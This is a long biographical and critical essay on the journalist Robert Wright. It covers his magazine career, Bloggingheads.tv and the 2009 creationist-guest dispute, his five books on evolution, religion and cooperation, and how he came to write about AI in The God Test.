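# Robert Wright: science journalist, author of Nonzero and commentator on AI

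## His career as a reporter, editor, interviewer and teacher

Robert Wright (born 1957) is an American journalist. His first five books are about evolution, religion and the direction of history, and his sixth, *The God Test* (2026), is about artificial intelligence. He also publishes the NonZero Newsletter and hosts its podcast. Both take their name from game theory, in which a non-zero-sum situation is one where both sides can win or both can lose. His other lasting interest is evolutionary psychology, the study of the human mind as a product of natural selection.

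Wright is not a computer scientist, but he has written about computers on and off since 1983, when he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune profile, *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, described him as close to the heads of the AI companies in expecting great disruption soon, but far from them on China. This unusual combination of views probably explains much of the attention he gets, along with the audience he has built over two decades of online interviews.

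### Princeton and the first magazines

After a year at Texas Christian University in the late 1970s, Wright transferred to Princeton. There he studied sociobiology, the forerunner of evolutionary psychology, and took a course from John McPhee, a writer of long factual narratives. According to McNally's *Encounters with the Archdarwinian*, the course was called "The Literature of Fact", and McPhee's compliments turned Wright towards writing. Wright gave a similar account in *Two Bloggers Set Up a Web Site To Go Head to Head*, a late 2006 profile in The New York Sun: "I was destined for law school." In his senior thesis, written under the politics professor Fred Greenstein, he argued that President Eisenhower had confronted Senator Joseph McCarthy more assertively behind the scenes than most people believed.

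Wright worked as an editor at The Wilson Quarterly and as a senior editor at *The Sciences*, the New York Academy of Sciences' magazine, where he wrote a column called "The Information Age". Biographical notes often credit him with a National Magazine Award for the column. His publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *Robert Wright*, lists the award, in the category of essay and criticism, but doesn't name the column or the year. ScienceWriters' *'The Sciences' Wins Award for Excellence from Magazine Group* counted two awards to the magazine in that category by the mid-1990s, so the claim is plausible, but the link to the column rests on the biographical notes.

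He was a senior editor at The New Republic, a Washington political weekly, and ran the magazine for several months. In the mid-1990s he and his friend Mickey Kaus, who liked to attack Democrats more than Wright did, took turns writing its TRB column. Wright edited Andrew Sullivan's copy before Sullivan became the magazine's editor, and Wright says Sullivan called him "robo-editor".

### Two technology stories

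Wright reported on the internet for The New Republic in the summer of 1993. In the previous ten weeks or so, major American newspapers had run 173 stories mentioning it, up from 22 in the same period a year earlier. *Overhearing the Internet* (Wright, 1993) drew on a couple of dozen hours he spent in newsgroups, public discussion boards that then numbered somewhere between 2,500 and 6,000. He mostly read without announcing himself. He quoted a Mensa member defending the IQ score on his résumé, parents comparing notes on spill-proof cups, and someone on a suicide board listing the things that kept them alive.

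The software drew each discussion as a tree, with replies branching off the posts they answered, and Wright compared the trees as a crude measure of conversation. A board for progressive activists was mostly press releases that nobody answered. A radical-left board had rich, branching arguments, largely because enemies of the left kept starting them. Towards the end he ran two small experiments. He asked a golf group why standard sets no longer included a 2 iron, and got four public replies and two private ones within two days. Then he asked five newsgroups how the internet had affected people's lives. About twenty people answered, nearly all enthusiastically, and he warned readers that they were not a representative sample.

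The article poses six "Big Questions" about the internet. Wright doubted that it would rescue democracy, because cheaper organising would help pro-life groups and corporations as much as the grassroots left, and more mobilised interests would mean more gridlock. He saw faint signs that opponents might learn to understand one another, though Rush Limbaugh's fans seemed unmoved by reminders that the radio host, a champion of family values, had divorced twice. He expected few hate groups on the open boards, since serious ones would want somewhere less visible. He did not think the internet would deeply change human existence. He hoped it might weaken the nation-state, and he thought it would probably weaken physical community.

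Much of this has lasted well. Wright saw that people would settle into a few narrow groups, "liberating yet confining", and that a technology people turned to for community could also deepen cultural fragmentation. He was too optimistic about how people would behave online. He called cyberspace "a stunningly civil place" and attributed the civility to the human wish to be liked. By his own description, though, he was watching mainly hackers, scientists and others with an institutional connection. This small, selected population could explain the civility just as well as human nature could, and the much larger internet that followed was far less civil.

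His cover story for Time, *Can Machines Think?* (Wright, 1996), appeared on March 25, 1996. It followed the first match between Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov had won the month before with three wins, one loss and two draws, according to Maclean's' *Chess Master Beats Computer* (1996), and Wright's article describes his "narrow escape from a historic defeat". Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov a year later, in 1997, as Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records. Wright has since confused the two matches. Discussing his record as a technology reporter on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he recalled the cover as the one from "when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov".

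Wright used chess to introduce a broader discussion of machine intelligence. He explained the Turing test, in which an interrogator types questions to hidden people and computers and tries to tell which is which. He also corrected a common misreading by explaining that Alan Turing proposed the test to replace the question of whether machines think, which Turing considered too meaningless to discuss. Wright then reported that AI researchers at the time took for granted that "simple" things, such as making small talk, recognising a face and getting a joke, were the hardest for computers.

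Wright then turned to consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose book *The Conscious Mind* was a month from publication, thought that progress in AI deepened the mystery of consciousness, while another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, thought it was clearing the mystery up. Wright explained Chalmers's argument using Cog, a robot then under construction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cog's synthetic skin would one day touch an object and send data to its processor, which might order the hand to pull back. Those signals would explain the whole movement. A person who touches something hot has signals of the same kind but also feels pain. If the signals are enough to move the hand, what is the pain for? Chalmers called this the "extraness" of consciousness, and he expected better machines to make it more obvious, because everything they did would have a purely physical explanation.

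Dennett answered that nothing is left to explain. If the mind is the brain, he argued, consciousness has a function because the brain has one. Wright admitted that he could not see the difference between saying consciousness is nothing more than the brain and saying it doesn't exist. He added that this did not make Dennett wrong, since the two camps often failed to understand each other.

The piece is still a useful guide to the philosophy, but Wright's account of the engineering was only as reliable as his sources. Chatbots have since disproved the belief that small talk was beyond computers. He did notice where the change would come from, remarking that recent progress in recognizing faces had come from parallel computers built somewhat like the brain, but he gave the point only a paragraph.

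Wright later wrote a column for Slate. He was a guest columnist for The New York Times in April 2007 and contributed to its online opinion pages in 2010. He became a senior editor at The Atlantic on January 1, 2012, and had left that position by February 2015.

### Bloggingheads.tv

By then Wright had spent a decade putting conversations online. In 2002 he started MeaningofLife.tv, where he interviewed thinkers such as the physicist Freeman Dyson, the entomologist E. O. Wilson and Dennett about science, philosophy and religion. The engineer Greg Dingle developed the site, Slate sponsored it, and the Templeton Foundation, which supports work on science and religion, funded it.

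Wright next launched Bloggingheads.tv with Kaus and Dingle on November 1, 2005. It grew out of long telephone calls between Wright and Kaus, which Kaus thought more useful than anything he wrote. The production method was cheap. *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools* (Zimmer, 2009) describes how two people talked by phone while each recorded their own side with a webcam, and then both uploaded their recordings. Viewers saw them side by side on a split screen, usually for about an hour, without commercial breaks. Dingle added a tool that let viewers link to any moment in a conversation. About a year after the launch, The New York Sun reported 150,000 visitors a month.

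Early guests included Anne-Marie Slaughter, Byron York and Ann Althouse. Lichtenberg, a regular viewer in those years, remembers Ezra Klein, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Megan McArdle. The economist Glenn Loury and the linguist John McWhorter became regulars, and a weekly slot called Science Saturday featured researchers and science writers.

Kaus argued that bloggers who mostly linked to their friends lived in cocoons, and that having to persuade someone in real time got them out. Wright thought it was harder to be snide to someone directly than to be snide about them. Bloggingheads.tv explains its format in terms of non-zero-sum games. It says that two people often miss an outcome that would suit them both because neither can see the matter from the other's side, and that the site aims to help them see it. The Nonzero Foundation has run the site since January 2012. The founders offered no evidence,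 beyond their own experience, that watching such conversations changes how viewers think.

### The 2009 dispute over creationist guests

A public quarrel over how far this openness should go began in August 2009. Science Saturday carried a conversation between Ronald Numbers, a historian of science, and Paul Nelson, a creationist who believes the earth is only thousands of years old. Numbers never challenged him on that belief. Scientists who appeared on the site complained, and the staff member in charge agreed to call the episode a failed experiment. A few weeks later McWhorter interviewed the biochemist Michael Behe, a leading advocate of intelligent design, the doctrine that a designer must have made some features of living things. McWhorter, who had proposed the pairing, began by calling Behe's latest book "absolutely shattering".

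The site took the interview down the same day at McWhorter's request. According to Beliefnet, Wright was away on a silent meditation retreat. Christianity Today's *Boycotting Bloggingheads* (2009) reported that he put the interview back four days later. On August 31 he held a conference call with two regular contributors, the physicist Sean Carroll and the science writer Carl Zimmer, who both then quit.

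Carroll gave his reasons in *Bye to Bloggingheads* (2009), a post on his blog, Preposterous Universe. He objected to conversations about the scientific merits of intelligent design with someone who believed it had any. He did not mind religious guests talking about religion, or scholars discussing intelligent design as a social movement. He argued that viewers who know nothing about a subject have to trust the site to pick serious people, and that each contributor lends the site some of their own credibility. Wright had compared Bloggingheads to a television network, whose guests are not responsible for every other programme, but Carroll thought it was more like a single show. Zimmer's standard was that everyone in a forum about science should rely on relevant peer-reviewed research. He had hoped to hear of some editorial oversight on the call, but did not.

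Wright replied in the comments at Preposterous Universe that staff had arranged both conversations without his knowledge and that he would probably have approved neither. He said the Behe interview broke a guideline he had given them more than a year before, that Behe should appear only with a real expert in the relevant biology. He had now told staff to clear such bookings with him. He would not promise to exclude creationists permanently. He could imagine questioning them about their theological motives, and he would welcome a debate between Behe and the biologist Richard Dawkins. Some commenters had also brought up the Templeton Foundation. Wright said it had once paid for a four-month series on Bloggingheads and that, as far as he knew, no creationist had appeared in it.

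This refutes the suspicion that Wright was promoting creationism. It does less to answer Zimmer's worry about weak oversight, since staff had ignored a guideline and the editor-in-chief had not known about the bookings. Carroll would have objected even if oversight had been perfect. He replied that he had not wanted a pledge, only agreement that anyone appearing on the site could be presumed not to be a crackpot. He added that it would have bothered him about as much if an expert had interrogated Behe.

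The biologist Jerry Coyne was harsher than Carroll and Zimmer. In *Sean Carroll and Carl Zimmer quit Bloggingheads for promoting creationism* (Why Evolution Is True, 2009), he blamed "the accommodationist Robert Wright" and urged other contributors to resign unless they got assurances. Coyne and Wright were already fighting over Coyne's hostile review of *The Evolution of God*, which Wright said misrepresented his book. The science writer John Horgan, a critic of intelligent design, thought Carroll and Zimmer had overreacted. He told Christianity Today that influential ideas need to be challenged for as long as they remain influential. That is a fair defence of inviting Behe, but hardly of McWhorter's interview with him, since McWhorter didn't argue with him.

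### The newsletter and podcast

During Donald Trump's first term, Wright started a weekly newsletter called Mindful Resistance. He told Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, that he worried some of Trump's opponents were so reactive that they were helping him. The newsletter gathered more than 11,000 followers. In September 2019 he renamed it Nonzero. In a post about the change, published just after John Bolton left the White House, Wright described Bolton as a near-perfect case of tribal psychology, sure that his side was right and incurious about how an adversary saw things.

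Wright's podcast, Nonzero, was earlier called The Wright Show, and The Creative Independent's *Robert Wright* mentions it under that name alongside the Mindful Resistance newsletter. Apple lists 536 episodes from 2012 to 2026. The show still appears on the Bloggingheads site, so it grew fairly directly out of the webcam dialogues. In February 2026 Wright added a group of allied newsletters, and *Announcing the NonZero Network* (Wright, 2026) offered them to his paying subscribers at half price for a year.

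Much of Wright's output now concerns AI, along with Iran and China. NonZero Newsletter's *Sitemap* (2026) lists conversations with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee on whether an AI takeoff had begun and with the policy researcher Lennart Heim on Anthropic's Mythos model and China. Later guests, listed on Bloggingheads.tv, include Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist who has worked on AI alignment, and Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates.

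### Teaching posts

Wright has taught as a visitor, without a permanent academic post. In the early 2000s he taught occasional courses at Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania, including a graduate seminar, "Religion and Human Nature", and an undergraduate course on the evolution of religion. According to a biographical note at Cato Unbound, he taught in Princeton's philosophy department and Pennsylvania's psychology department. He also held a visiting fellowship at Princeton's Center for Human Values. He and the philosopher Peter Singer taught a Princeton graduate seminar on the biological basis of moral intuition, probably the ethics seminar that The New York Sun mentioned in late 2006. In 2014 he taught "Buddhism and Modern Psychology", a six-week course on the online platform Coursera.

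He was Visiting Professor of Science and Religion at Union Theological Seminary in New York in 2019, the only firm date for the appointment. Shermer (2026), in *Are We Building a God?*, a podcast page from August 2026, says he "currently" holds the post. But that sentence appears to be out of date, because it matches word for word his standing biography at Simon & Schuster, which does not mention *The God Test*.

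### What reporting can and cannot settle

Wright wrote articles about computers in the 1980s and 1990s, so he can check his present opinions about chatbots against them, which few other commentators can do. He has spent much of the time since then getting people who disagree to explain themselves at length. That is good preparation for judging whether a critic has understood the view being criticized, or whether an argument about foreign policy leaves out how the other government sees things.

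Wright's career has prepared him poorly for measuring what an AI system can do. He has made his living by writing, editing and interviewing, and on technical questions he depends on whom he asks and on what the field believes that year, even after a long interview. In 2025 the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, and Wright had them on his podcast. Alan Rozenshtein later described the episode to him on *Scaling Laws*: Wright would name something AI could do, his guests would reply that it was useless, and this went on for ninety minutes. Rozenshtein found it hard to listen to but also one of the best podcast episodes he had heard. Listeners could hear exactly where the two sides disagreed, but finding out which side was right would require testing the AI systems.

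## Five books on evolution, religion and the direction of history

Before *The God Test*, Wright wrote five books about what science implies for morality and meaning. He read the work of biologists, anthropologists, game theorists and historians of religion, interviewed some of them, and based his arguments on their results. He did no experiments or fieldwork of his own for the books.

### *Three Scientists and Their Gods*

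Wright's first book, published in 1988, profiles three men with sweeping theories. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, thought the universe was fundamentally a computer, which might be working out the answer to some question. The biologist E. O. Wilson studied how ants run a colony using chemical signals, then explained human social behaviour, including religion, by natural selection. Kenneth Boulding, an economist and a Quaker, saw both life and economies as growing stores of know-how. Wright himself argues that information connects physics, biology and society, and that a scientifically minded person may still ask whether it all has a purpose.

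Fredkin's theory had no experimental support, and most physicists did not take it up. This counts against Fredkin more than Wright, who was writing profiles. But Wright returned to the question about purpose in his later books and made his own arguments about it.

### *The Moral Animal*

*The Moral Animal* (1994) is an introduction to evolutionary psychology. Wright argues that love, guilt, envy and other emotions exist because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. These emotions don't necessarily make people happy, and they may misfire in modern cities because they evolved in small hunter-gatherer groups.

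The theory came from a handful of biologists. W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that a gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and *c* is the number the helper loses. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the help must give a brother or sister more than two extra offspring for each one the helper loses. Robert Trivers explained help between unrelated people as an exchange of favours over time. He also argued that whichever sex invests more in each offspring will be choosier about mates.

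Wright tells much of this through Charles Darwin's life. When Darwin became engaged to Emma Wedgwood, he wanted an early wedding, and she suggested waiting several months. Wright reads the letters as showing male eagerness and female wariness, as Trivers's theory would predict, though he grants that Victorian manners played a part.

The book also contains the account of bias that Wright has used ever since. When two people trade favours for years, each does better by overrating what they have given and underrating what they owe, and a sincere claim is more persuasive than a lie. Natural selection should therefore favour people who believe their own slanted accounts. The same reasoning applies to quarrels and alliances. People tend to blame a friend's bad behaviour on circumstances and an enemy's on character. Wright argues that these ordinary biases produce most tribal behaviour once people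 have taken sides, so his explanation of tribalism doesn't require a special instinct for hating outsiders.

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist and the best-known critic of evolutionary psychology, attacked the book in The New York Review of Books in 1997. Wright had called the sweet tooth the classic example of an adaptation that has outlived its use, since it evolved where there was fruit but no candy. Gould called this "pure guesswork in the cocktail party mode" and pointed out that Wright offered no neurological evidence about sweetness or fossil evidence about diet. Wright defended himself in a letter to the Review and, at greater length, in Slate.

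The book best answers the charge that such stories can't be tested when it discusses other species. Trivers's theory predicts that females will compete for mates where males invest more in the young, and they do in sea horses and some wading birds. This is a real test, because the prediction could have been wrong. The evidence does little to support the Darwin example, though, because the couple would probably have written much the same letters whether they were moved by evolved wariness or good manners.

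Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist who admired the book, raised a different objection, that Wright sometimes wrote as if moral principles must be imaginary because our moral sense evolved. Pinker argued that such principles can have a logic of their own, however people came to grasp them.

### *Nonzero*: how cooperation grows

*Nonzero* (1999) is the most ambitious of the five, and the one Wright's later work draws on most. Radical Middle reported that President Clinton called it "astonishing" and urged his staff to read it. In the introduction, which he republished as *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001), Wright describes the book's core pattern: new technologies make new kinds of mutually beneficial interaction possible, social structures evolve that realize those benefits, and societies grow larger and more complex as a result.

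His smallest example is the Shoshone, who lived in the dry Great Basin of the American West. Shoshone families mostly foraged on their own. When jackrabbits were plentiful, a dozen or more families worked under a temporary leader, called the rabbit boss, to drive the rabbits into nets hundreds of feet long.

The table below reduces the hunt to two families. The numbers, which are invented for illustration, show rabbits caught, with family A's catch first.

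| | B joins the drive | B hunts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins the drive** | 10, 10 | 0, 4 |
| **A hunts alone** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

In a zero-sum game, one family's gain would always equal the other's loss. Here the total catch ranges from 4 to 20 rabbits, depending on what the families do. The net makes the joint drive worth joining. If a drive without one brought in only 4 rabbits each, neither family would have a reason to take part.

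Even with a net, A's best choice depends on whether B joins the hunt. A gets 4 rabbits by hunting alone, whatever B does. Joining brings A 10 rabbits if B joins too and none if B stays away. It is therefore stable for both to join or for both to hunt alone. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will join. Joining brings A an average of 10*p* rabbits, so A should join only if *p* is above 0.4. A rabbit boss who calls the families together can raise *p* above that level.

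The problem is harder if a family can cheat by hunting alone during the other's drive and get 12 rabbits, because it picks off the animals the drive has flushed out. Each family then does better alone whatever the other does, so they end up with 4 each when they could have had 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Matt Ridley explains in *The Origins of Virtue* with payoffs of one point each for mutual cheating and three each for cooperation. If the rabbit boss can take 3 rabbits from any family that poaches on the drive, cheating brings in only 9, and joining is again the best choice if the other family joins.

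Wright finds the same two needs, communication and trust, at every later stage. Writing and money make deals easier to arrange, and law and government make them safer. In *Technology and Interdependence*, a lecture at Stanford, Wright (2003) gave the example of the Hanseatic League, the medieval German trading alliance, which fought off pirates. A larger society then has more people exchanging ideas, so it invents more, and the cycle starts again.

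In Wright's account, war speeds this up. Members of a group that faces an enemy have a strong reason to cooperate, and well-organised groups tend to absorb or defeat the others. *Robert Wright's Nonzero and the growth of cooperative complexity* (Smith, 2019) quotes his summary: "competition between entities encourages integration within them."

Wright's main evidence is that societies in the Old World and the Americas developed in similar ways independently. After rising seas at the end of the Ice Age separated them, people on both sides invented farming and built chiefdoms and then states. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama found this persuasive in his largely admiring review, *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*. The pattern does suggest that none of these steps was a fluke.

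Fukuyama's next point, that most games have several stable outcomes and the players may settle on a bad one, is probably the most damaging criticism of the book. Economists have argued that China was stuck in a poor equilibrium for most of a thousand years. A dictatorship and a democracy can both supply roads and order, but it matters a great deal which one people live under. So even if history does lead to global governance, it might get there through nuclear war and arrive at a police state, and Wright's theory gives no support to the particular treaties and institutions he favours. A reviewer for the Independent Institute complained that Wright says little about game theory itself. The omission matters here because the rabbit table already has two stable outcomes, and nothing in it determines which one the families will reach.

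Wright had already conceded part of this in *The Storm Before the Calm*, where he allowed that the future could hold more freedom or less, and that "we could blow up the world." His remaining claim is about the very long run, so it is hard to use as a guide to any one decade.

A second problem is group size. Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, ask the reader to imagine 300 people in a battle. If one of them hangs back, the chance of victory hardly changes, but anyone who punishes the shirker bears the whole burden of doing so. Two families can watch each other, but there must be some further explanation for why anyone enforces the rules in a group of 300.

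Boyd and Richerson also show that the Shoshone cooperated on a larger scale than their reputation suggests. Fukuyama, summarising Wright, wrote that they scarcely organised above the level of the family, but Shoshone and Paiute hunters drove pronghorn, an antelope-like animal, into large corrals. Some people travelled as far as 90 kilometres to take part, and the hunts often lasted more than two weeks. Boyd and Richerson report an estimated average of 143 people per hunt, based on the length of 43 corrals in north-eastern Nevada. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the builders finished each corral in one twelve-hour day. The hunts fit Wright's point that people cooperate when there is something to gain, but fit less well with his use of the Shoshone as an example of near-minimal social organisation.

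### Direction and purpose

In *Nonzero*, Wright argued as a scientific thesis that evolution and history tend towards greater complexity and wider cooperation. In a small part of the book, he also speculated that this direction may be a sign of purpose.

Gould rejected the idea that evolution has a direction. "Humans are here by the luck of the draw," he wrote. He argued that life began about as simple as it could be, so it had room to vary only toward greater complexity. Some lineages would become complex by chance even if nothing favoured complexity, and most living things are still bacteria.

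Wright agreed that a rerun of evolution would not produce humans with five fingers on each hand, but he thought it would very probably produce some intelligent species with tools. One reason was arms races. The bombardier beetle evolved a chemical spray against its attackers, which favoured predators that could get around the spray, and each side's advances favoured further advances by the other. Another reason was that useful traits keep reappearing. Smith lists Wright's examples: eyes evolved dozens of times, flight at least three times and many-celled bodies more than ten times. Wright compared the result to a lottery, in which any given winner is very lucky but someone was always likely to win.

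This answers Gould quite well on complexity but less well on intelligence. Eyes evolved independently many times, while technological intelligence evolved only once that we know of. Pinker made this point in an exchange with Wright in Slate in 2000, saying that humanlike intelligence was no more "in the cards" than an elephant's trunk. He added that weapons have also become deadlier throughout history, and nobody calls lethal weaponry our destiny. Wright replied that intelligence is different because it starts cultural evolution, which then develops much faster. That explains why intelligence matters so much once it exists, but it doesn't show that intelligence was likely to evolve.

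Wright begins his argument for purpose with a poppy seed. In *The Storm Before the Calm* he says it is reasonable to call becoming a poppy the seed's destiny, even though some seeds end up on bagels. He reasons that a seed is likely to become a poppy in the right conditions, that it otherwise dies, and that natural selection has in a sense designed its DNA for that outcome. He then asks whether life on earth as a whole might resemble the seed. The weak point of the analogy is that biologists know poppy seeds were shaped by competition among plants over many generations, but nobody has observed a population of competing biospheres.

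His other argument starts from the puzzle about consciousness that Chalmers had posed in Wright's Time article. Wright thought that because experience gives life meaning, the mystery of why it exists left room for talk of higher purpose. He complained that Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* discussed how a brain could produce consciousness but not why it should. Wright's argument depends on that mystery, so it won't persuade readers who accept Dennett's view that nothing is left to explain.

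The two men also argued directly about purpose. Wright interviewed Dennett on camera for MeaningofLife.tv and afterwards wrote that Dennett had conceded that evolution shows some signs of a higher purpose. Dennett denied conceding this. Even by Wright's account, the dispute was about whether evolution resembles a designed process closely enough to be evidence for a designer, which an admission from Dennett would not have settled.

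Wright also discussed the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He saw Teilhard's idea of the noosphere, a planet-wide web of thought, as a vague forecast of the internet. He found Point Omega, where Teilhard thought evolution was heading, mostly obscure.

### *The Evolution of God*

*The Evolution of God* (2009) was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. In it Wright applied the reasoning of *Nonzero* to scripture, arguing that people tend to find tolerance in their religion when they stand to gain from outsiders, and reasons to fight when they see outsiders as rivals. The Carnegie Council's introduction to his talk *The Evolution of God* (2010) puts this in terms of game theory, with zero-sum relations making a religion exclusionist and violent. For most of the book, the "god" that evolves is only an idea in people's heads.

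Wright draws on biblical scholarship, archaeology and anthropology. He starts with hunter-gatherer gods, who had little interest in morals. In a review, the psychologist Paul Bloom recalled a thunder god that got angry if people combed their hair during a storm. Wright thinks religious belief is probably a by-product of mental habits, such as paying attention to strange news and looking for someone to blame, that evolved for other reasons.

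Josiah and Paul are examples of this mechanism. King Josiah of Judah, in the seventh century BC, brutally suppressed the worship of every god but Yahweh. According to The Week, this suited his political needs better than those of his heirs. Paul was trying to hold together congregations of different ethnic groups across the Roman Empire, and preaching brotherly love between them helped. Wright compares him to an entrepreneur with a good business model.

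Historians and critics of religion objected to how much this leaves out. The reviewer for The American Prospect said the book omits the Talmud, Augustine and Luther, and pointed out that "facts on the ground" can justify a hard line as easily as a conciliatory one. The historian Russell, in his review *A God of the Times*, doubted that human thought moves in any particular direction, citing genocide and atomic weapons among his evidence. He added that most Jewish and Christian scholars credit Israel's monotheism more to revelation and theological reflection than to politics. The method is also a problem, because scholars dispute the dates of many biblical passages, and anyone who dates a passage partly by its tone can't then use it to show that tone follows circumstances.

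Jerry Coyne attacked the book on other grounds, calling it "creationism for liberals" in a 7,000-word piece in The New Republic. The American Prospect attributed their disagreement to Wright's belief that evolution has a built-in direction, as well as his talk of God. Wright thought Coyne had misrepresented him. In a reply to another critic, the science writer Nicholas Wade, he clarified that he was agnostic about a deity and that, if there is one, it works through natural selection and the moral sense that natural selection produced.

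On that evidence, "creationism" is the wrong word, since Wright does not propose that a god intervenes to make species. The philosopher Troy Jollimore made a better objection in a review that Banks reprinted in *NBCC Featured Review*. Wright had suggested that natural selection is so powerful that it needs a special explanation. Jollimore replied that if every impressive explanation needs a further explanation, God will need one too. He also rejected Wright's comparison between believing in God and believing in electrons. Nobody can picture either one accurately, but physicists have plenty of evidence that electrons exist.

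### *Why Buddhism Is True*

*Why Buddhism Is True* (2017) returns to the biases described in *The Moral Animal* and proposes meditation as a treatment. Natural selection favoured perceptions and feelings that helped genes spread, whether or not they were accurate. A hiker in rattlesnake country may briefly see a lizard as a snake, because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed snake. Wright thinks much of ordinary desire, anger and self-regard misleads people in a similar way. Mindfulness meditation, in which a person watches feelings come and go without acting on them, can correct some of these errors.

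Wright's central example is a plantain weed he noticed on a meditation retreat. He had spent years trying to kill plantain weeds at home, but this one looked as beautiful as the plants around it. He concluded that "weed" was a judgment he had been adding to what he saw. He argues that people do the same to one another when they see an enemy as entirely bad, and he hopes that more meditation would lead to less tribalism.

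Besides Buddhist texts, Wright used psychological research on the theory that the mind is modular, meaning that it is a set of partly independent systems with no single part in charge. He thinks this supports the Buddhist teaching that there is no fixed self. As evidence for the effects of meditation, he used some brain-scanning studies and a good deal of his own experience. None of this evidence can show that meditation reduces political hostility in large numbers of people.

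Evan Thompson, a philosopher of mind, criticised both halves of the argument in *Why I Am Not a Buddhist* (2020). He called the first mistake Buddhist exceptionalism, the belief that Buddhism is superior to other religions or is really a kind of mind science. He argued that ideas such as no-self and awakening belong to a religious path and do not become scientific findings when separated from it. He also rejected the evolutionary psychology, including the idea that the mind is made of modules shaped in the Stone Age.

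Wright responds to part of this in the book, saying that he is defending a naturalistic Buddhism, without reincarnation, and that "true" in the title applies only to Buddhism's diagnosis of suffering and delusion. This answers the charge that he covertly relies on the supernatural. Thompson's objection to the modular mind is more serious, because if the psychology is wrong, it can't confirm anything in Buddhism.

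### What a synthesis can establish

A writer who does no original research can still find things that specialists miss. *Nonzero* is valuable because Wright compares Polynesian chiefdoms with the merging of single cells, which few archaeologists do. When researchers in separate fields independently find the same pattern, that is evidence for it.

The difficulty with synthesis is choosing sources. The reviewer for The American Prospect was impressed by Wright's reading but couldn't tell why he relied on some scholars and ignored others just as prominent. A synthesis also inherits the faults of its sources. Amy Wax, reviewing *The Moral Animal* in a law journal in 1996, meant it as praise when she attributed most of the book's incoherences to the research and not to Wright's exposition.

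All five books share the premise that natural selection can explain the human mind, including its moral feelings. In the last four, Wright adds that those feelings favour people themselves and their allies, and that people can come to see past them, particularly when they need one another. He told Tricycle that non-zero-sum relations push people towards the view that nobody can be fully happy until everyone is. Elsewhere he has said that further moral progress is not guaranteed.

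The account of tribalism depends on what ancestral groups were like. Boyd and Richerson argue that foragers regularly cooperated in the hundreds, perhaps for several hundred thousand years, and that human psychology evolved to support this. They admit that their examples are not a random sample. If they are right, people are better equipped to cooperate with strangers than *The Moral Animal* suggests, and Wright's hopes for a wider moral circle would have firmer support in biology than he gave them.

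## How he came to AI, and what The God Test says about it

In 1983, Wright phoned people in the field of artificial intelligence while researching an article on the subject for The Wilson Quarterly. He recalled in *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 episode of Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that one of them told him to talk to Geoffrey Hinton if he wanted to "hear the gospel" about neural networks. Most AI researchers were then trying to make machines reason by applying formal rules to symbols. Hinton wanted to connect large numbers of simple units, a little like brain cells, that would all work at once. In *The God Test*, Wright (2026) remembers one substantive claim from his call with Hinton, that these networks would prove their value as chips got better and cheaper. Hinton was right, but Wright didn't see how much would follow from it. His article came out in the winter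 1984 issue.

In 2010 Wright had Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on his podcast. Yudkowsky had once looked forward to the singularity, the point at which AI starts improving itself so fast that life on earth changes completely, but by then he mostly feared it. Wright was dismissive, and now says he was "kind of a jerk". Wright (2023) reposted the recording in April 2023 as a "Golden Oldie". He still thinks an AI takeover is less likely than more ordinary disruption, but he can no longer rule it out.

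GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, changed Wright's mind about how far AI had come. He was under contract to write a book about cognitive empathy, or understanding how a situation looks to someone else, so he tested the model on that. He described a teacher humiliating a student with a sarcastic remark, then asked GPT-4 what a classmate who was attracted to the student's girlfriend would be feeling.

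In Lichtenberg's retelling, the story was about a professor, and GPT-4 answered with one word, "schadenfreude". Wright's *Transcript of "A Chat with ChatGPT-4"* shows that the story was about a teacher and that GPT-4 listed five possible reactions, in this order: schadenfreude, opportunism, sympathy, indifference and anxiety. Wright told the model he would have stopped after the second. The answer is still impressive, but it's weaker evidence than a single word would have been, because five guesses that different cover most of what the classmate might feel.

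That spring The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google and was warning about AI. Wright reread his 1984 article, watched a lecture Hinton had given in 2018, and decided that he had got the main point backwards. His next book, *The God Test*, was published in June 2026.

Published research supports most of the book's claims about how models represent words and some of its claims about understanding. Wright uses his own chats with AI models as illustrations. His warning about the kinds of AI that users will favour is mainly an argument about incentives, supported by a few experiments. He argues by analogy when he compares training to evolution, or the world's connected minds to a brain.

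### What he got wrong in 1984

The 1984 article used the sentence "John threw a ball for charity." A listener may first picture John hurling a sphere, then realise that he hosted a dance. Wright described a network proposed by the AI researcher Jerome Feldman, in which each sense of a word had its own node. The "host" node was closely connected to the "dance" sense of "ball", which was closely connected to "charity". These three would reinforce one another and outweigh the "hurl" node. For this to work, somebody who knew English had to create the nodes and set the connections.

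Nobody does this for a large language model. The model starts with text that means nothing to it, and training repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict what comes next. The model stores each word as a vector, a list of numbers set during training.

Wright explains vectors with a map of animals. The horizontal axis is how lethal an animal is and the vertical axis is how fast it is, so a rattlesnake might sit at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The distance between two animals is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

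- rattlesnake to scorpion: √((8 − 5)² + (3 − 2)²) = √10, or about 3.2
- rattlesnake to tiger: √((10 − 8)² + (10 − 3)²) = √53, or about 7.3

On this map, a rattlesnake is closer to a scorpion than to a tiger. An LLM's map has thousands of dimensions, but the same formula works with more terms. Words that are close together tend to overlap in meaning. For example, "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree".

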